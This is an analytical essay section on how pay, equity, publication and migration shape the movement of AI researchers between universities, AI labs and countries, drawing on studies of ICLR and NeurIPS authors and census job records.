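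### How much pay explains

Pay can change individual decisions. Tulloch hesitated over a $500,000 pay cut in 2016, and DeepSeek's departures slowed after it gave its staff share options. Meta made the largest reported offers in 2025 and still had a far lower ratio of arrivals to departures than Anthropic. This is weaker evidence against the effect of pay across whole labs than it seems, because Meta's ratio covers thousands of people who received no such offer, and the job cuts at FAIR probably lowered it.

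The reported offers went to very few people. Suppose a lab pays 20 stars $50 million a year each and 1,980 other technical staff $1 million each. The stars are 1% of the staff and receive a third of the money, but the median is still $1 million. Journalists hear about the top offers because recruits, rivals and investors talk about them, and the reported figure is often the most an offer could pay under the best conditions. The $320,000 to $405,000 before shares that Anthropic was advertising for staff software engineers in August 2026 is a better guide to an ordinary contract, according to Fore.

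Averages can mislead in the same way. Anthropic employees' equity is reportedly worth $232 billion in total, an average of about $44 million each (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). If the earliest 300 employees held 80% of it, the other 5,000 would have an average of about $9 million each, and recent recruits would have much less.

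Rising share values are the best financial explanation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's success in competing with Meta and Google for researchers, but they explain the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI less consistently. Between early 2023 and March 2025, investors' valuation of Anthropic rose about fifteenfold, from $4.1 billion to $61.5 billion, and OpenAI's rose about tenfold, from $29 billion to $300 billion. Staff at both stood to lose a great deal by leaving, yet Anthropic kept a higher proportion of its early recruits in SignalFire's data, so other factors probably contributed to that gap.

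The larger gap in Zeki's figures for 2025 is easier to explain with money. Anthropic's valuation nearly tripled between March and August of that year, while OpenAI's rose by two-thirds between March and October. Staff at Anthropic therefore had more to gain by staying, whatever they thought of its mission. To separate the effects of pay and mission, the labs could compare employees who did the same work but joined in different months, and whose unvested shares had risen by very different amounts. If employees who would forfeit little by leaving stayed as often as those who would forfeit millions, pay would be a poor explanation for Anthropic's retention.

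## Moves from universities to labs and between countries

AI companies were hiring from universities long before they began bidding for each other's staff. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) uses American employment records up to 2021. It found that AI researchers who left a university for a company gained 63% in pay and wrote about 64% fewer papers, relative to those who moved to another university. Companies mostly attracted researchers early in their careers. The biggest recent change in movement between countries is that more graduates of Chinese universities work in China. But counts of top researchers usually rely on published papers, so they miss many people at labs that keep their work secret.

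### Young, highly cited researchers

In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) used the employers listed on papers to detect automatically when researchers moved. For example, if a researcher's papers listed a university until 2018 and Google from 2019, the method would record a move in 2019. The team then estimated the chance that a researcher still at a university would leave for industry.

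Jurowetzki, Hain and two others studied the subject again in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), this time using the OpenAlex database. They found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. In *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), Sanders and Schneier cite the study's finding that a researcher with about five years' experience and some of the field's most cited papers was 100 times as likely to leave for industry in the next year as a ten-year veteran with average citations.

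That 100-fold difference combines the effects of career length and citations, so it doesn't show how much each one matters. It is also a ratio of two chances predicted by a model, and both could be small. If a veteran's chance of leaving within a year were 0.05%, a young star's would be only 5%. Age alone makes a much smaller difference in Akcigit and colleagues' data, where about 6.6% of academic AI researchers under 40 left for industry in 2021, compared with roughly 3.4% of those of all ages.

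Sanders and Schneier say the study covered nearly seven million papers, but *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of research on scientific progress, gives its size as 1.7 million papers and 143,000 researchers. The larger number may include papers used only in part of the analysis.

After moving to industry, researchers tended to publish papers that were less novel and had less impact, and the decline grew the longer they stayed. Companies may steer people towards duller work, but the decline could also reflect what companies let their staff publish, because the database contains only that work. If a lab releases its side projects and keeps its best methods secret, its researchers' published work will look worse even if their research has improved.

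### Pay and papers after leaving a university

Akcigit and colleagues avoided part of this problem by linking publication records to confidential job records at the US Census Bureau, which let them follow 42,000 AI researchers even after the researchers stopped publishing. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. After adjusting for inflation, the top 1% in industry earned about $294,000 a year more than the top 1% in universities in 2001, and about $1.5 million more in 2021.

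To estimate what changed with a move, one study compared academics who left for industry with others of the same age and field who switched universities in the same period, so that both groups were people willing to change jobs. Three years later, those who went to industry were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. They produced about six times as many patents, though few of them had patented much before the move.

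The pay rise was larger than most researchers would seem to need in return for publishing less. Someone who could earn $100,000 at another university would get about $163,000 in industry. The median doctoral candidate in Sauermann and Roach's survey wanted 18% more to give up publishing completely, or $118,000 in this example. That leaves $45,000 to make up for any other drawbacks of the job, such as less freedom to choose projects.

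These figures cover only people who accepted an offer. Researchers offered only 20% more than their university pay may have stayed, so the average offer was probably worth less than the average accepted one. On the other hand, the records leave out unexercised options and later gains in the share price, although they include shares once they vest. Not everyone had to choose between the sectors. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021.

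Akcigit and colleagues also found that young researchers increasingly went to large, established companies. After 2017, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 left for companies with over 1,000 employees and at least 20 years of history rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other companies stayed at 2.6%. Google was founded in 1998, so some of the rise may have come from Google reaching the 20-year minimum. Meta, founded in 2004, and OpenAI would have counted among the other companies throughout.

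### How a conference paper leads to a job

Publishing papers can also help researchers get jobs where they then publish less. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) tested this in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, using submissions to ICLR, a leading AI conference that makes public its referees' scores and the papers it rejects. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020, and compared those whose papers were accepted with those whose papers were rejected but who had similar scores, backgrounds and job histories.

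Having a paper accepted raised an author's chance of moving to one of six big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers. This is good evidence for the career-concerns theory, because authors whose papers were narrowly rejected had presumably done work of similar quality but had less to show employers. The result also gives young researchers who want a job at a secretive lab a reason to publish first.

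For male students, acceptance increased moves to the six companies but not to tenure-track university posts, which can lead to a permanent job. For female students, it increased moves to tenure-track posts but not to the companies. Women may have preferred university jobs, or companies may have recruited men more actively. The career records aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

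Five years after joining one of the six companies, researchers were publishing about 57% fewer papers than those who had taken tenure-track posts. The difference was 46% for AI papers and 65% for other computer science papers. Some of it might have arisen anyway, because the people who joined companies had been publishing unusually fast beforehand, perhaps to impress recruiters. Those who joined companies also went on to publish more AI papers in the most-cited 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the lower impact that Jurowetzki and his co-authors found. Companies may publish fewer papers but choose ones that attract attention.

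The six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, and every author in the experiment submitted their first paper before ChatGPT was released. Labs now have more money to offer, and they can test applicants directly, so a paper could matter more or less than it did then.

### Recruiting people who had not planned to leave

A company's job offer might persuade a contented scientist to leave, or might only help one who already wanted to. In *Matching or Clashing*, Dreier, Goethner and Lawson (2025) asked 469 scientists in Germany whether they intended to leave for the private sector and whether a company had offered them a job. They then checked where the scientists worked about three and a half years later.

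The intention to leave was the best predictor of a move to industry, and an offer made a move more likely for people who already had that intention. Scientists with an offer but no intention to leave were the least likely to go, even compared with those who had neither. The offers didn't necessarily discourage them from leaving, since companies tend to approach successful scientists, who also have the best prospects at a university, and some may have used an offer to get better terms there.

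The sample covers many fields, not just AI. Few German scientists can have received offers anything like Meta's in 2025, and a large enough offer might persuade someone who would ignore an ordinary one. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every departure as a success for the recruiter.

Preferences also matter at the start of a career. Roach and Sauermann (2024), in *Academia or Industry?*, surveyed more than 3,000 science and engineering PhDs, first as students and again once they had full-time jobs. The career preferences they stated as students, rather than their ability, explained who went to industry and who got a tenure-track post. Among those who stayed in universities, ability strongly predicted who got a tenure-track job rather than another research or teaching post.

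Most researchers who went into industry therefore didn't do so because they weren't good enough for a professorship. AI may differ from science in general, since its most cited young researchers were unusually likely to leave universities. Companies could be selecting them for ability or noticing them because their papers were famous.

Students and postdoctoral researchers have to find another job soon anyway, so a company doesn't need to persuade them to leave a permanent post. Established professors are a much smaller source of recruits. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) cites a count by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who found that 221 AI professors at North American universities took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, about 15 a year. According to *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence*, the share of new American AI PhD graduates who went into industry rose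 from 40.9% in 2011 to 70.7% in 2022, while the share who took academic jobs halved to 20%.

### Top researchers in China and the United States

By one widely used measure, more leading AI researchers now work in China than in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, found that 41% worked in China in 2025, up from 27% in 2022, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%.

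A "top" researcher here is one who had a paper accepted at NeurIPS. The conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Ma and Yang examined more than 10,000 of those authors. With a sample that large, chance has little effect on the 2025 figures, but the 2022 sample was much smaller. Ma and Yang defined a researcher's origin as the country where they took their first degree, so someone born in China who took a first degree in California counts as American.

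Two changes contributed about equally to China's rise. The share of these researchers with first degrees from China grew, and so did the share of that group who work in China. Multiplying the two gives the proportion of all top researchers who both studied and work there:

- 2022: 46% × 57% = 26%
- 2025: 57% × 69% = 39%

If the proportion working in China had stayed at 57%, the 2025 figure would have been about 32%. So roughly half of the increase came from China producing more of the world's top researchers, and half from a larger proportion of them working in China.

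The United States still gains more people than it loses. For every top researcher with an American first degree who works in China, about 30 with Chinese first degrees work in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The United States employs 34% of the world's top researchers, but only 13% of the world's top researchers took their first degree there. About 89% of those American-educated researchers work in the country, so they account for about 12 points of the 34%. People who took their first degree elsewhere account for the other 22. American labs therefore depend heavily on foreign graduates' willingness and ability to come.

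The number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States may have grown even though their share fell. The number of papers at the conference roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. If the number of authors doubled too, the number working in the United States grew by almost half.

### Researchers missing from conference papers

Researchers who join a closed lab and stop publishing drop out of the NeurIPS count, even if they stay in the same country and their research is as good as before. Google led the count in 2022, but Peking University had replaced it by 2025. Google restricted publication during those years, so its fall may partly reflect fewer papers rather than fewer good researchers.

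Secrecy could account for much of the decline in the American share of top researchers, but most of the rise in China's share must have another cause. As an extreme case, suppose there were 1,000 top researchers in 2022, 460 in the United States and 270 in China, and none changed country. For the American share to fall to 34%, 182 of the 460 would have had to stop publishing. China's share would then have risen only to 33%, or 270 of the remaining 818.

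The bias is worse for comparisons between labs. Suppose two labs each hire 100 researchers from universities, and 80 publish again at the first lab but only 10 at the second. A study that relies on papers would count eight times as many hires at the first lab. Infrastructure engineers, who often have no papers, would be missing from both counts. Even Akcigit and colleagues' job records include only people who have published at least once, so they would miss an engineer who joined OpenAI straight from a first degree and never published.

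### DeepMind's share of hiring by region

Zeki's data come from public information about people's jobs, so they can include staff at secretive labs. They show that DeepMind's share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49% to 18.6% in three years. Nolan reports that this was the sharpest drop Zeki recorded for a major AI lab in any region. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, named Mistral, Anthropic and the superintelligence groups at Microsoft and Meta among those taking DeepMind's place.

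DeepMind's share of hiring could collapse without Europe losing any researchers. If a researcher in London joins Anthropic's office there instead of DeepMind, the regional hiring shares change but the number of researchers in Europe does not. Ma and Yang found that Europe had become slightly more attractive as a place for top researchers to work since 2022, even though ETH Zurich and Oxford had dropped out of their list of leading institutions.

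Labs can also open offices where researchers already live. DeepMind opened a laboratory in Singapore in November 2025. In Ma and Yang's ranking, the National University of Singapore had climbed from 25th to 13th since 2022, and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. A graduate there can now join an American company without emigrating, so a new office may attract people who would have refused the same job in California.

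### Choices that the records can't explain

In their 2021 study, Jurowetzki and colleagues acknowledged that they had no salary data, which made researchers' motives hard to separate. Akcigit and colleagues have since added salary data, but their records don't show how much computing power a researcher gained or how much freedom they lost. Motives are still hard to separate because most people who leave a university for a big company get more money, more computing power and new colleagues at the same time.

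Factors unrelated to the employer also affect which country researchers work in. Ma and Yang think more Chinese graduates work in China because its AI industry offers them more jobs and because the United States has tightened visa rules for Chinese graduate students. A Peking University graduate who works in Beijing because she turned down Google raises China's share by the same amount as one who could not get an American visa, so the share alone can't distinguish between these reasons.
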